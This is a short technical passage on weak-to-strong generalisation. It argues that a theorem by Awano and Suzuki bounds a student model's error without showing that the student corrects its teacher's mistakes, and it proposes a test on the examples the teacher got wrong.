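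This account and expansion mostly explain different things. The theorem's bound on target-task error has a floor that depends partly on the teacher's errors, so it does not show that the student corrects them. Awano and Suzuki call the student stronger because it learns the teacher's skill and keeps others that the teacher lacks. Testing the student on target-task examples that the teacher got wrong would distinguish this from pseudo-label correction. If the student repeated those mistakes and kept its other skills, the theorem would still describe it well, but there would be no correction for expansion to explain.
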